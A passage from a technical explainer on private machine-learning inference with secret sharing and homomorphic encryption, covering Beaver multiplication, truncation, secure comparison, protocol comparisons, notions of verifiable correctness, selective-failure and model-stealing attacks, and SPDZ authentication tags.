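Since d and e are now public, the right-hand side is a sum of shared numbers multiplied by public ones, which the servers can already compute. Here is the whole multiplication modulo 101, with a = 20, b = 33 and c = 54 (20 × 33 = 660, which leaves a remainder of 54).

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 62 | 46 | 7 |
| y | 90 | 16 | 5 |
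| a | 71 | 50 | 20 |
| b | 15 | 18 | 33 |
| c | 80 | 75 | 54 |
| x − a, opened | 92 | 97 | 88 |
| y − b, opened | 75 | 99 | 73 |
| Share of the product | 79 | 57 | 35 |

Server 1 computes its last entry as 80 + 88 × 15 + 73 × 71 + 88 × 73, which is 79 modulo 101. Server 2 computes 75 + 88 × 18 + 73 × 50, which is 57 modulo 101. Only server 1 adds the term de, which is 88 × 73. The two shares add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101.

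The opened 88 reveals nothing about x, because a was random and 88 would have been equally likely for any x. This holds only if each triple is used once. If the servers used the same a for x = 10, they would open 91, and the difference 91 − 88 = 3 would reveal the difference between the two inputs. The method also assumes that both servers report their numbers honestly. If server 2 returned 58 instead of 57, the client would get 36 and could not detect the error without an extra check.

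Triples do not depend on the input, so the parties can prepare them before the client has one. This splits a protocol into an offline phase, which prepares random numbers, and an online phase, which uses them up. Published running times often cover only the online phase. The triples can come from a trusted dealer, homomorphic encryption, or the oblivious transfers that comparisons also use.

Replicated and Shamir shares allow multiplication without triples. With replicated shares, the product has nine terms xᵢyⱼ, and for each term some server holds both xᵢ and yⱼ. Server 1, for instance, can compute x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁. Each server adds three terms, masks the sum with a random share of zero and sends it to a neighbour, so that every server again holds two pieces of the result.

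With Shamir shares, each server multiplies its share of x by its share of y. If y = 5 is shared using the line 5 + 12z, the three servers hold 17, 29 and 41, and the products with their shares of x are 23, 24 and 38 modulo 101. These products lie on a parabola, the product of the two lines, so it takes three servers to recover its value at zero: 3 × 23 − 3 × 24 + 38 = 35. Another multiplication would raise the degree further, so the servers first bring it back down. Usually, they add a random mask that they have already shared at both degrees. One server reconstructs the masked product and shares it again at the lower degree, and then every server subtracts its lower-degree share of the mask. The servers can add up thousands of products before reducing the degree, so a long weighted sum needs no more traffic than a single product.

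### Truncation

After a fixed-point product, the servers have to divide by the scale without seeing the product. If each server divides its own share and rounds down, the result is often wrong. Take a modulus of 256, a scale of 4 and a product of 35. With the shares 20 and 15, the servers get 5 and 3, which add up to 8, close enough to 35/4 = 8.75. The shares 200 and 91 also represent 35, since they add up to 291 and 291 - 256 = 35, but the servers then get 50 and 22, which add up to 72. The extra 64 is the 256 that the modulus removes from 291, divided by 4.

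One remedy is to check whether the shares wrapped around the modulus and, if they did, subtract the excess. *SecONNds* (Balla, 2025) does this check with a secure comparison, which is resource-intensive. The check takes far fewer resources after a ReLU, when both parties know that the value is not negative. The shares then wrapped if and only if at least one of them lies in the upper half of the range, which the parties can determine with a single logical AND on hidden bits. Cheetah, a 2022 system, delays truncation until after the ReLU for this reason.

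ABY3, a three-server system from 2018, instead uses prepared shares of a random number r and of r divided by the scale. With r = 100 and a scale of 4, the servers open 35 + 100 = 135, divide it by 4 to get 33, and subtract their shares of 25, which leaves 8. This fails if the masked number wraps around the modulus. With r = 240 and a modulus of 256, the servers would open 19, divide it to get 4, and subtract 60, which leaves −56. A modulus much larger than any product makes this unlikely. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses an extension of this method and bounds its failure probability by roughly the size of the product divided by the modulus. It works modulo 2^61 − 1 with 13 binary digits after the point, so a product worth 16 is stored as 2^30 and fails about once in two billion truncations.

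Even without wraparound, the last digit can be off by one, but in Balla's tests on an image classifier, these errors changed the final scores by only 0.0015% on average.

### Finding the sign of a hidden number

ReLU needs the sign of x, which a server can't determine from its share alone. Modulo 256, the shares 200 and 91 add up to 35, while 200 and 21 add up to 221, which represents −35. Server 1 holds 200 in both cases. The sign is the top bit of the sum, so it depends on the top bits of both shares and on whether adding the lower seven bits produces a carry. In the first case the lower bits are 72 and 91, which add up to 163 and produce a carry because the sum is at least 128. In the second case they are 72 and 21, which add up to 93, so there is no carry.

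The servers check for a carry by testing whether server 1's 72 is greater than 127 minus the other server's number. Each server knows one of the two numbers being compared and must not learn the other. Andrew Yao posed this in 1982 as the millionaires' problem, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. There are three main ways to solve it.

To build a garbled circuit, one party writes the comparison as a circuit of logic gates. It gives every wire two random 128-bit labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's truth table so that the input labels unlock only the correct output label. The other party receives one label for each input bit and works through the circuit without learning what the labels mean. It gets the labels for its own input by oblivious transfer, a procedure in which the receiver obtains one of the sender's two messages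 without revealing which one or learning anything about the other. Garbling takes only one round of communication, but every bit turns into ciphertexts of 128 bits or more.

**Oblivious transfer and bit triples.** The parties can also keep the bits themselves as shares, where the hidden bit is the exclusive or (XOR) of the two shares. XOR then needs no messages, and each AND uses up a Beaver triple of bits, which the parties can make from two oblivious transfers. Balla's comparison of x and y goes from the lowest bit to the highest and updates a hidden bit L, which is 1 if x is smaller than y so far:

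$$L_i = (\lnot x_i \land y_i) \oplus (\lnot(x_i \oplus y_i) \land L_{i-1})$$

The first bracket is 1 if x has a 0 and y has a 1 at this position, and the second keeps the old result if the two bits agree. For 5 (101 in binary) and 6 (110), L is 0 after the lowest bit, 1 after the middle bit and still 1 after the top bit, so 5 is smaller. For 32-bit numbers, this takes 63 ANDs and just under 256 bits of traffic, compared with around 340 bits for the method in Cheetah.

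**Function secret sharing.** Here a dealer splits a function instead of a number. Suppose the servers calculate modulo 8, where 0 to 3 are the non-negative numbers and 4 to 7 stand for −4 to −1. The dealer draws a mask, say r = 3, and writes down for every possible masked value u = x + r whether x is non-negative. For u from 0 to 7, this gives the table 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. It then splits the table into two random-looking rows:

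- Server 1 receives 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0.
- Server 2 receives 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0.

If x = 2, the servers open u = 5 and look up their entries for 5, which are 0 and 1. The XOR is 1, so x is non-negative, but neither server can work this out alone. During the online phase, the servers communicate only to open u.

A table for 64-bit numbers would have 2^64 entries. Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai showed how to compress each row into a short key whose length grows only with the number of bits. Nawaz, Gulati and colleagues, in *Accelerating 2PC-based ML with Limited Trusted Hardware*, use these keys in Otak, which runs on two semi-honest clouds. They report 460 times less traffic for ReLU than with garbled circuits, with slightly more computation. Every comparison needs fresh keys, which must be generated by someone who knows r. In Otak, sealed hardware at each cloud generates them. Systems with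 a separate dealer must deliver the keys beforehand, and this offline traffic offsets part of the reduction.

Whichever method they use, the servers finally multiply x by the hidden bit, which is 1 if x is non-negative and 0 otherwise, to get shares of ReLU(x).

### Why the nonlinear layers dominate the traffic

A convolution output may combine hundreds of products, but the servers add these locally and exchange messages only about the total. A comparison works on every bit of a number separately, and nearly every step needs an AND.

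Zhang and colleagues count the messages for a Shamir-based protocol that Liu, Xie and Yu presented at USENIX Security in 2024. Each convolution output requires communicating two numbers per server, regardless of filter size, while each ReLU requires about 370. Their measurements with 21 servers agree fairly well with this. A convolution with 50,176 outputs took 0.8 MB of online traffic per server, or 16 bytes per output. A ReLU on 4,096 values took 17 MB, or about 4,100 bytes per value. The gap is smaller in the offline phase, because the random numbers for truncation add about 1,500 bytes per convolution output.

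Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window of an image, is also resource-intensive. A window of four values needs three comparisons.

The nonlinear layers' share of the traffic depends on the protocol. Balla ran several systems on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier. In CrypTFlow2, from 2020, comparisons, pooling and truncation caused about 82% of the traffic. In Balla's own system they caused about half, because its comparisons send less data and its convolutions send large ciphertexts.

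### Two families of protocols

Papers often directly compare two kinds of early system, although they suit different clients. In the first, the client sends its shares to several servers and waits for the answer. In the second, the client carries out the computation jointly with one server, which knows the weights.

| System | Who computes | Linear layers | ReLU | Misbehaviour it tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
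| SecureML (2017) | two servers | additive shares, Beaver triples | garbled circuits | semi-honest only |
| ABY3 (2018) | three servers | replicated shares | binary circuits on shared bits | semi-honest, with a variant for one malicious server |
| Falcon (2020) | three servers | replicated shares | binary circuits on shared bits | one malicious server |
| Delphi (2020) | client and server | homomorphic encryption offline, shares online | garbled circuits | semi-honest only |
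| Cheetah (2022) | client and server | homomorphic encryption online | oblivious transfer | semi-honest only |

SecureML showed that two servers could train and run small neural networks on secret shares. ABY3 used three servers and introduced a way to convert between shares of integers, which suit linear layers, and shares of bits, which suit comparisons.

For a linear layer in Delphi, the client sends the server an encrypted random vector r before the input is known. The server multiplies it by its weights W, subtracts a random vector s and returns the result, which the client decrypts to get Wr − s. Once the input x is known, the client sends x − r, and the server computes W(x − r) + s. The two results add up to Wx, so they are shares of the layer's output, and the online phase needs no encryption for this layer. Cheetah encrypts online again but arranges the numbers so that the server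 needs no rotations, the slowest operation on ciphertexts. According to Balla, it ran three times faster than CrypTFlow2 with less than a tenth of the communication.

When the client takes part in the computation, it does not have to trust two companies not to collude, because the server is the only other party. However, the client must stay connected through every layer, do much of the computation and send or receive all the traffic. With outsourcing, the clinic would upload about 2 MB to each server for one 512 × 512 slice of its CT scan, using 64-bit numbers. It could then disconnect until the answer is ready, while the servers handle the heavy traffic between them.

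### SecONNds

Balla's system, SecONNds, is one of those in which the client takes part. For a convolution, the client encrypts its share of the input and sends it to the server. The server adds its own share, multiplies by the weights, adds a random mask and sends the result back. The client decrypts the result and keeps it as its new share, while the server's new share is the negative of the mask. Each ciphertext goes through only one layer, so noise does not build up across layers and the server does not bootstrap. For ReLU and max pooling, the parties use the bitwise comparison described above.

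Balla tested it on SqueezeNet with ImageNet photographs, using 37-bit numbers with 12 bits after the binary point. The correct label was among the network's top five guesses 79.6% of the time, as in earlier work. Each inference required 420 MiB of traffic and took 2.8 seconds with a GPU on the server, or 3.6 seconds without one. Cheetah took 12 seconds on the same equipment without a GPU. These times exclude preparing the 340 million bit triples that each inference uses up, which takes another 8.3 seconds and 17 MiB.

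The times also depend on a fast connection. Both parties ran on the same processor, and the protocol needs 4,630 rounds of messages because each step of the comparison waits for the one before. At 40 milliseconds per round, waiting alone would take about three minutes. A variant that combines the bits in a tree needs more ANDs but only 1,084 rounds, or about 43 seconds of waiting. Sending the 420 MiB would take another 35 seconds at 100 megabits per second. A clinic on an ordinary internet connection should therefore expect a minute or more per image.

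SecONNds is secure only against semi-honest parties. A second version produces output that matches the unencrypted fixed-point network's bit for bit. Balla calls this "verifiable", but it does not let the client detect a cheating server. The second version took 11 seconds and 834 MiB.

### SSNet

*SSNet* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses Shamir shares to outsource the computation to three or more servers. Any k servers can together recover the data. The scheme uses 2k − 1 servers, the fewest that can multiply shared values, so recovering the data takes two servers out of three or three out of five. A trusted source prepares the random numbers. The servers must be semi-honest, although the design allows for extra servers whose shares could expose errors.

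On a local network of three cloud machines with GPUs, ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, took 4.5 seconds and 2.18 GB of traffic. CryptGPU, a 2021 system with replicated shares, took 25.8 seconds and 6.56 GB. The unprotected network takes 0.03 seconds. The smaller ResNet-101 took 3.2 seconds with three servers and 5.5 with five. Distance slowed it more, to 68 seconds when Duan and colleagues placed the three servers in Virginia, Ohio and Massachusetts.

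Much of the speed comes from a shortcut for ReLU. The trusted source gives the servers shares of a random positive number β and of its inverse. The servers multiply x by β, and one of them reconstructs the product, applies ReLU to it and sends the result to the others, which remove β using their shares of the inverse. This takes one round, whereas the bitwise comparisons in earlier three-server systems take several.

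Multiplying x by a positive β does not change its sign, so the server that opens the product learns which activations are positive, negative or zero, although Duan and colleagues write that β keeps x confidential. If a pooling layer follows, all values in a window share the same β, and the server also learns their ratios. Truncation has a similar leak, because its mask is a multiple of the scale and leaves the discarded low digits visible. Whether someone could reconstruct a scan from this information is an open question, but it is more than a single server should learn from Shamir shares. SSNet's times are therefore not a fair benchmark for protocols that keep the sign secret.

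### Packing several numbers into one polynomial

Liu, Xie and Yu's protocol scales to dozens of servers but sends a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues reduce the amount of data with packed Shamir sharing, in which one polynomial hides several numbers at different points. For example, a parabola can take the values 7 at z = 0 and 5 at z = −1 and still have one random coefficient. One share reveals nothing about the two numbers, two shares reveal something about them, and three recover both. In general, a polynomial of degree d that hides k numbers protects them against only d − k + 1 colluding servers.

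A ReLU applies the same function to every activation, so the servers can process k activations together with roughly the same work as one. For convolutions, Zhang and colleagues pack the weights at the same position in k different filters into one polynomial, and k copies of a pixel into another. Multiplying the two polynomials once gives the products for k output channels. If another convolution follows, the servers have to repack the results, which takes one more round.

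Zhang and colleagues reran the older protocol as a baseline, but replaced its comparison step, which leaked private information, with a slower one. The table shows their results for AlexNet on small colour images, including the offline phase, with a simulated delay of 40 milliseconds and a bandwidth of 100 megabits per second. In each pair, the first figure is for the protocol by Liu, Xie and Yu and the second is for the packed one.

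| Servers | May collude | Numbers per polynomial | Traffic per server (MB) | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 2 | 260 → 187 | 57 → 77 |
| 21 | 7 | 4 | 271 → 109 | 99 → 95 |
| 31 | 12 | 4 | 270 → 108 | 140 → 130 |
| 63 | 20 | 12 | 278 → 51 | 288 → 164 |
| 63 | 3 | 29 | 278 → 41 | 274 → 163 |

The largest saving, a factor of 6.8, is in the last row, where any four of the 63 servers could together learn something about the data. Ordinary Shamir sharing could protect against 31 colluding servers. Protecting against 20 still saves a factor of 5.4, which seems a much better trade-off. With 11 servers, however, the packed protocol is slower than the old one, because the extra computation outweighs the saved traffic. A clinic seems unlikely to hire 63 independent operators, so these gains matter more for large consortia. The protocol is also secure only against semi-honest servers.

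*Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) uses packed shares only for the nonlinear layers and ordinary Shamir shares for the matrix products. The protocols for the layers include the conversions between the two. Li, Hao and Chen report 3.6 to 6.1 times less traffic than Liu, Xie and Yu, and 1.5 to 4.3 times shorter running times over long distances.

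### Language models

Secret-sharing systems usually approximate softmax and GELU with several polynomials, each for its own interval, and use comparisons to find the interval that contains the input. Unlike an FHE server, they can therefore handle values outside the expected range by choosing another polynomial.

PUMA, a 2023 system for three semi-honest servers with replicated shares, took about five minutes to generate one token with LLaMA-7B. SIGMA, published in 2024, uses function secret sharing on GPUs, with two semi-honest servers and a dealer that prepares the keys. It ran Llama 2 13B in under a minute.

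Protection against malicious servers has been harder to extend to models of this size. According to *SMASH*, a 2026 framework, earlier systems with such protection slow down drastically on large models, mainly because the traffic for nonlinear operations grows with the square of the number of servers and converting between kinds of shares adds substantial overhead. *SMASH* aims to solve both problems for language models run on several servers, some of which may be malicious.

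## What it means for a returned result to be correct

Belfort lists "No proof of correct computation" among Bel-0's limitations. It guarantees only the secrecy of the prompt and the answer, and says the missing proof is not a weakness of encrypted computing, because conventional cloud AI services do not give their clients one either. This comparison is fair for dishonest servers, but encryption makes honest mistakes harder to notice, because an ordinary provider can see when its outputs are garbage and a server working on encrypted data cannot.

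Encryption alone cannot prevent false answers, because a server that can compute on ciphertexts can also alter them. In the toy example of encrypted addition, the server had the list (507, 363, 503) and the sum 711, which the client decrypted to 7. If the server adds 100 to the sum, which requires no key, the client gets 8. The server can also make up an answer. A public key in CKKS is an encryption of zero that the client hands out so that others can encrypt messages for it. Anyone who has it can re-randomise this zero and add a message, so the server can encrypt "no bleed" without using the scan. Secret shares are just as easy to alter.

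### Completeness and soundness

A result can be right or wrong only relative to a function that both sides agreed on beforehand. For the clinic this function is f(x, w), where x is the scan, w is the weights, and f includes the rounding and the polynomial approximations. If f left these out, an honest server's approximation error would count as cheating. A language model needs a longer specification. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proof system for commercial language models, includes the number formats, the hidden prompts, and the rule for choosing tokens at random with that rule's secret key. Otherwise two honest runs could produce different texts.

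When the client receives an answer y, it runs a check that accepts or rejects it. Viand and colleagues separate three properties that earlier definitions often mixed:

- **Correctness:** if the server follows the protocol, the answer decrypts to f(x, w).
- **Completeness:** if the server follows the protocol, the client accepts.
- **Soundness:** no server with realistic computing power can make the client accept a wrong answer, except with negligible probability.

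A check that accepts everything is complete but not sound, and one that rejects everything is sound but not complete. The soundness error measures how far a check falls short of perfect soundness:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{\text{cheating servers}} \Pr[\text{the client accepts and } y \neq f(x, w)]$$

For approximate schemes such as CKKS, y only has to lie within some tolerance of f(x, w) to count as correct. A cheating server can shift the answer within that tolerance and still meet the definition, which matters if the clinic's score is close to the cut-off for a bleed.

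The soundness error, ε, is the probability that a wrong answer is accepted, which differs from the probability that an accepted answer is wrong. If ε is 1% and the server cheats on every request, the client accepts about one answer in a hundred, all of them wrong. If the server can try a hundred times, it has a 63% chance of getting at least one false answer through. Cryptographers therefore aim for much smaller values, such as 2^(−40), or about one in a trillion. Song applies this limit to the whole lifetime of the service and allows for a provider that makes up to 2^64 attempts. Song's completeness target is that an honest service fails to produce a proof at most about once in a million responses.

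A small ε gives little assurance if the definition of a wrong answer is too lax. With Song's default settings, a response counts as bad only if at least half of the computational work or half of the generated tokens broke the rules. A provider could therefore replace just under half of the tokens in every response and always pass. Song acknowledges this and chose the thresholds to catch cheating that affects a whole response, such as switching to a cheaper model. Lowering both thresholds to 10% would make the proofs require about 6.6 times the resources. Even 10% seems too lax for a written radiology report, where inserting the word "no" can reverse the finding.

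### Committing to the weights

If the owner keeps the weights secret, the client does not know which weights w the server should use. For this case, Viand and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires only that when the client accepts y, at least one set of weights makes the function return y. This rules out very little, because setting some weights suitably and the others to zero can produce any y, as in their example of a server that always returns "no bleed".

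A commitment solves this problem. In the simplest version, the owner combines the weights with a long random number and publishes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the result. The hash does not reveal the weights, and the owner cannot later find different weights that match it. The server must then show for every answer that it used the committed weights. If the weights are public, the client can compute the hash from the published file.

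The server has to commit to its model before the client tests it. Viand and colleagues point out that a client might first run queries with known answers to check the model's accuracy, and that the server could then swap in a worse model. In *Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the server commits first and then proves, without revealing the weights, that the committed model reaches the claimed accuracy on test data that the client chose. If the server saw the test data before committing, it could pick weights that had memorised the data.

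### Four claims about an answer

People who call an answer "verified" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | Suitable evidence | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights are intact | The file matches its published fingerprint | The server loads another file |
| The server used the agreed model | A link between this answer and the commitment | The server makes an arithmetic error |
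| The server did the arithmetic correctly | A check of the computation | The server used other weights |
| The prediction is true of the patient | A later scan or a doctor's diagnosis | The next prediction is false |

Chen and colleagues note that SPDZ, a family of secret-sharing protocols that detect cheating servers, does not ensure that the server used the claimed model. The servers prove only that they computed correctly with whatever weights someone entered at the start. *Fusion*, by Dong, Weng and colleagues, likewise lists the accuracy of the model and the correctness of the computation as separate goals, since a server can follow every step of a protocol with a bad model.

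Tests that look only at outputs do not distinguish these claims well. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models gave outputs that were statistically incompatible with the reference weights. The cause could be a different model, more coarsely rounded weights or faulty software. Passing a test is also evidence only for the period when the test was run. In their audit of resellers, Zhang and colleagues caution that they could not tell whether the services switched models over time.

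No cryptographic check can establish that the prediction is true. If the committed network misses 5% of bleeds, a verified service will also miss 5%. A proof of accuracy on test data helps the clinic choose a network, but that accuracy is an average, so the proof can't establish that the prediction for the next patient is true.

### From stopping the run to delivering the answer

When a check fails, the clinic knows something went wrong but still has no diagnosis. Multi-server protocols differ in what they guarantee when this happens.

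| Guarantee | If a server cheats |
|---|---|
| Security with abort | The run stops, and the client may not know who cheated |
| Identifiable abort | The run stops, and the honest parties learn the identity of at least one cheater |
| Guaranteed output delivery | The client receives the correct answer anyway |

Under security with abort, one malicious server can stop every run without consequences. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas (2015) studied the second guarantee for this reason in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*. It lets the clinic identify the cheating server, drop it and start again. But restarting has several drawbacks, which Rivinius, Reisert and colleagues (2022) list in *Publicly Accountable Robust Multi-Party Computation*. The client has to supply its input again, and the remaining servers may have to repeat the resource-intensive offline phase, because its random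 numbers can depend on which servers take part. If a different server cheats in each run, the total running time can grow in proportion to the number of servers.

Guaranteed output delivery is the strongest of the three, but Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that it requires an honest majority. Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues give a short argument for why secrecy and delivery conflict in *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*. Suppose five servers hold the result and any three of them may be malicious. For the client to get its answer even if those three stop responding, the other two must be able to recover it. But then any two servers can recover it, including two malicious ones.

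Even with an honest majority, designers have to trade privacy against the guarantee of getting a result. In an example by Rivinius and colleagues, reconstructing a value takes two thirds of the servers. With nine servers, three malicious ones could not stop the run, and five colluding ones could not read the data. A single FHE server can always refuse to answer, although the clinic would know that server was responsible.

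Some protocols also let outsiders repeat the check. *Publicly Auditable Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Baum, Damgård and Orlandi, 2014) extends SPDZ so that anyone with the record of the messages can check the output, even if every server was corrupt. Its online phase takes about twice as much work as SPDZ's. Public checking is separate from guaranteed delivery, because a run that anyone can audit may still end without an answer. Rivinius and colleagues combine the two.

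A clinic might want an outsider to check a result if it had to defend a diagnosis in court. For FHE, Viand and colleagues allow the check to depend on the client's secret key, because only the key holder can read the answer anyway. To let an outsider repeat such a check, the clinic would also have to give that person the means to decrypt the scan.

### A smaller model and a rare input

Suppose a client pays for a model with 70 billion parameters, but the server runs one with 7 billion. The stored weights may be intact and the arithmetic flawless. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) observes that if the small model answers the client's questions well, the client cannot detect the substitution from the responses alone. The weak form of soundness does not rule it out either, since some set of weights for the large model would produce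 the same answer. Once the owner has committed to the large model, any answer from the small model that differs from the large model's is wrong by definition.

If the two models give the same output, the server has not violated soundness, even though the client paid for a computation that never took place. Song therefore uses a stronger notion called knowledge soundness, which requires the server to hold a record of running the committed model. Producing this record afterwards takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly, so the server saves no work.

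Spot checks can miss a server that cheats only on rare inputs. *DiFR* (2025) proposes rerunning a random sample of a provider's outputs on a trusted machine, because systematic faults will show up across the sample. This is reasonable for a provider that always uses a cheaper model. But if the server falsifies one answer in 10,000, a client that reruns 1,000 random answers has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A sound check on every answer covers this case. Viand and colleagues' definition of soundness lets the adversary choose the input, so a check is unsound if the server can reliably cheat on even one input.

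Hiding the input does not stop the server from changing the results for a few scans. The server can compute f(x) + t(x) on the encrypted scan, where t is close to zero for nearly all scans and large for a few, though it never learns whether it changed a diagnosis. Bad training data or sabotage could also put a rare error in the committed weights. Soundness does not protect against this, because the server computes exactly the agreed function. A test set of 1,000 scans would probably miss the error too.

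### When the failure itself leaks information

A malicious server can also use the client's check to spy on the input. Suppose two servers compute ReLU by multiplying a hidden number x by a hidden bit s, which is 1 if x is not negative and 0 otherwise. When the servers open x − a for the Beaver multiplication, server 1 adds 1 to its share, so they compute (x + 1)s. Afterwards it subtracts 1 from its share of the result:

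$$(x + 1)s - 1 = xs + (s - 1)$$

If x = 7, then s = 1 and the result is 7, which is correct. If x = −7, then s = 0 and the result is −1 instead of 0. Suppose the client checks only the final answer and complains if it contains an error. The run fails only when x is negative, so server 1 learns the sign of x from the client's reaction. Cryptographers call this selective failure. It does not violate soundness, because the client never accepts a wrong answer.

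The formal definition of security with abort does exclude it. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (2024) uses the standard comparison of the real protocol with an imaginary one in which a trusted party collects the inputs and computes the results. The adversary may stop honest parties from receiving their results, but it must decide whether to do so knowing only the corrupt parties' inputs and outputs. The clinic's servers receive no output, so whether the run fails must not depend on the scan. A check that catches the altered share of x − a meets this requirement because it fails for every x.

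Honest parties can cause a similar leak by accident. Many proof systems work with an integer version of a language model, while the provider runs the floating-point version. The two can disagree on long texts or when two tokens are almost equally likely, and then an honest provider cannot produce a proof, which is a failure of completeness. Song points out that whether a proof fails depends on hidden values inside the model, and that any failure rate above zero leaks information about them after enough queries.

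With FHE, selective failure can reveal the secret key. In the toy example, the key is (1, 0, 1), and the server holds the list (507, 363, 503) and the sum 711. If the server adds 60 to the second entry, the client still gets 7, because the key has a 0 there. If it adds 60 to the first entry, the client gets 6.41 and rounds it to 6. If the client complains about wrong answers, the server can learn one entry of the key from each altered answer by seeing whether the client complains. A key with 800 entries would take 800 altered answers, and the server could then decrypt every scan the clinic had sent.

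The attacks on real schemes are more elaborate, but many use the same idea. Viand and colleagues describe a server that chooses very large weights, which push the noise beyond its limit and spoil the decryption. The server could still prove that it had evaluated the agreed function on these weights, so their own construction also requires a proof that the weights are in a range that makes the result safe to decrypt.

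A correct answer does not show that the input stayed private. Chen and colleagues describe an attack on protocols such as Delphi, where the server builds a garbled circuit that computes ReLU(x) − r, and r is a random mask known only to the client. The client obtains the labels for the bits of r by oblivious transfer. A malicious server can offer the label for 0 in both positions, so the circuit subtracts 0 and the server learns ReLU(x). The server can then finish the network on unencrypted numbers and adjust its final share so that the client gets the right answer, which means that no test of the answer can detect the attack.

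### Stealing the model through the answer

The model owner can also suffer if nobody checks what the server returns. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) examines an arrangement in which the owner rents a server to run its model for clients. The client encrypts its input under one key, the owner encrypts the weights under another, and decrypting the result takes both keys. The server sends the encrypted result to both parties. The owner partly decrypts it and passes it to the client, who completes the decryption. This prevents a client who obtains the encrypted model from decrypting it alone.

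The model owner helps decrypt the result but cannot see what it is decrypting. A server that colludes with the client can therefore return the encrypted weights instead of the encrypted answer. The owner partly decrypts them as usual, and the client completes the decryption and reads the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. The owner sees nothing unusual, so the server and client can repeat the attack until they have the whole model. Letting the owner inspect the result first would expose the client's private answer.

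Sperling and Kulkarni's remedy is to hide the owner's test values in some of the ciphertext's slots and to stop the decryption if the results for them are wrong. If d slots hold the client's data and m hold test values, the probability of stealing k weights undetected is at most

$$\left(\frac{d}{d+m}\right)^k,$$

plus a negligible chance of breaking the encryption or the hash function used for the comparison. With 2 test slots out of 1,024, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate that stealing all 32,768 weights of a small model, one at a time, would succeed with a probability of 1.5 × 10^(−28).

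Small thefts are much harder to prevent, since the same formula gives a 98% chance that a theft of ten weights escapes detection. Two test slots would also be a poor check on the client's answer, because a server that falsified one randomly chosen slot would escape detection 99.8% of the time.

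## Checks built into the shares: authentication codes and redundancy

In the multiplication modulo 101, server 2 could report 58 instead of 57 without the client noticing, because any two additive shares add up to a valid value. The servers can prevent this by attaching a tag to every shared value, computed with a key that none of them knows. This works even if all but one of them cheat. If a majority of the servers are honest, a simpler method is to hand out more shares than are needed to recover the value, so that a false share is inconsistent with the others.

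### A shared key and a tag for every value

*Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (Damgård, Pastro and colleagues, 2012) presented SPDZ, on which many later protocols build. The servers hold additive shares of a random key α. For every shared value x, they also hold shares of its authentication code (MAC), or tag, which is αx. For example, if α is 17 and arithmetic is modulo 101, the value 35 has the tag 17 × 35 = 595, which reduces to 90.

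| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Total modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 60 | 58 | 17 |
| Result | 79 | 57 | 35 |
| Tag of the result | 22 | 68 | 90 |

If server 2 reports 58, the result becomes 36, whose correct tag is 6 (17 × 36 = 612). The tag shares still add up to 90, so the check fails. To escape detection, server 2 would also have to add 17 to its tag share. But it has only its own share of the key, which is compatible with every key from 0 to 100, so it must guess, with a 1 in 101 chance of success.

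The servers can calculate the tags of new values from the tags of old ones. The tag of a sum is the sum of the tags, because α(x + y) = αx + αy, so a linear layer with public weights still needs no messages. For a multiplication, the three numbers in the Beaver triple have tags too. In the example, a = 20, b = 33 and c = 54 have the tags 37, 56 and 9, and the opened differences were 88 and 73. The tag of the product is therefore

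$$9 + 88 \cdot 56 + 73 \cdot 37 + 17 \cdot (88 \cdot 73),$$

which leaves 90, as it should. Each server evaluates this on its own shares, using its share of the key in the last term.

The input also needs tags, but the client must not learn the key. The servers prepare a random number whose tag they already share, and reveal the number only to the client. The client subtracts the number from the pixel value and publishes the difference. The servers add this difference to their shares of the random number, which gives them shares of the pixel value with a valid tag.

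In earlier protocols of this kind, every server had its own key and used it to tag every other server's shares, so the work grew with the square of the number of servers. SPDZ uses one tag for the value itself, and each server's work during the online phase hardly depends on the number of servers.

### The check before the answer

The servers can't check a tag without the key, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. Damgård and colleagues get around this by postponing the check. During the computation, the servers open masked differences such as x − a and carry on with whatever comes out. Some of these numbers may be false, but the random masks still hide the data. The check comes just before the answer:

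1. The servers open a random number r that none of them could predict. They multiply the values they have opened so far by r, r², r³ and so on, and add up the results.
2. Each server forms the same weighted sum of its tag shares and commits to it, so that it can no longer change it. It also commits to its shares of the answer and of the answer's tag.
3. The servers open the key and the committed sums of tag shares. The total must be α times the weighted sum of the opened values.
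4. If it is, they open the answer and check its tag in the same way.

For the opened values 88 and 73 and r = 3, the weighted sum is 3 × 88 + 9 × 73 = 921, which is 12 modulo 101. With a key of 17, the tag shares must therefore add up to 17 × 12 = 204, which is 2 modulo 101.

If the modulus is a prime p, a single false value passes with probability 1/p. With T opened values, a server might also be lucky enough to have its errors cancel in the weighted sum. That happens only if r is a root of a polynomial of degree at most T, which has at most T roots, so the soundness error of step 3 is at most

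$$\varepsilon \le \frac{T + 1}{p}.$$

For a 64-bit prime and 100 million opened values, this bound is about one in 180 billion. If the servers use an independent random weight for each value instead of powers of r, the bound falls to 2/p regardless of how many values they open. A small prime requires several keys. Modulo 101, reducing the chance of forging a single value to about one in a trillion would take six keys and six tags per value.

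The check also prevents the selective failure in which a server adds 1 to x − a, because the tags are then wrong whatever x is.

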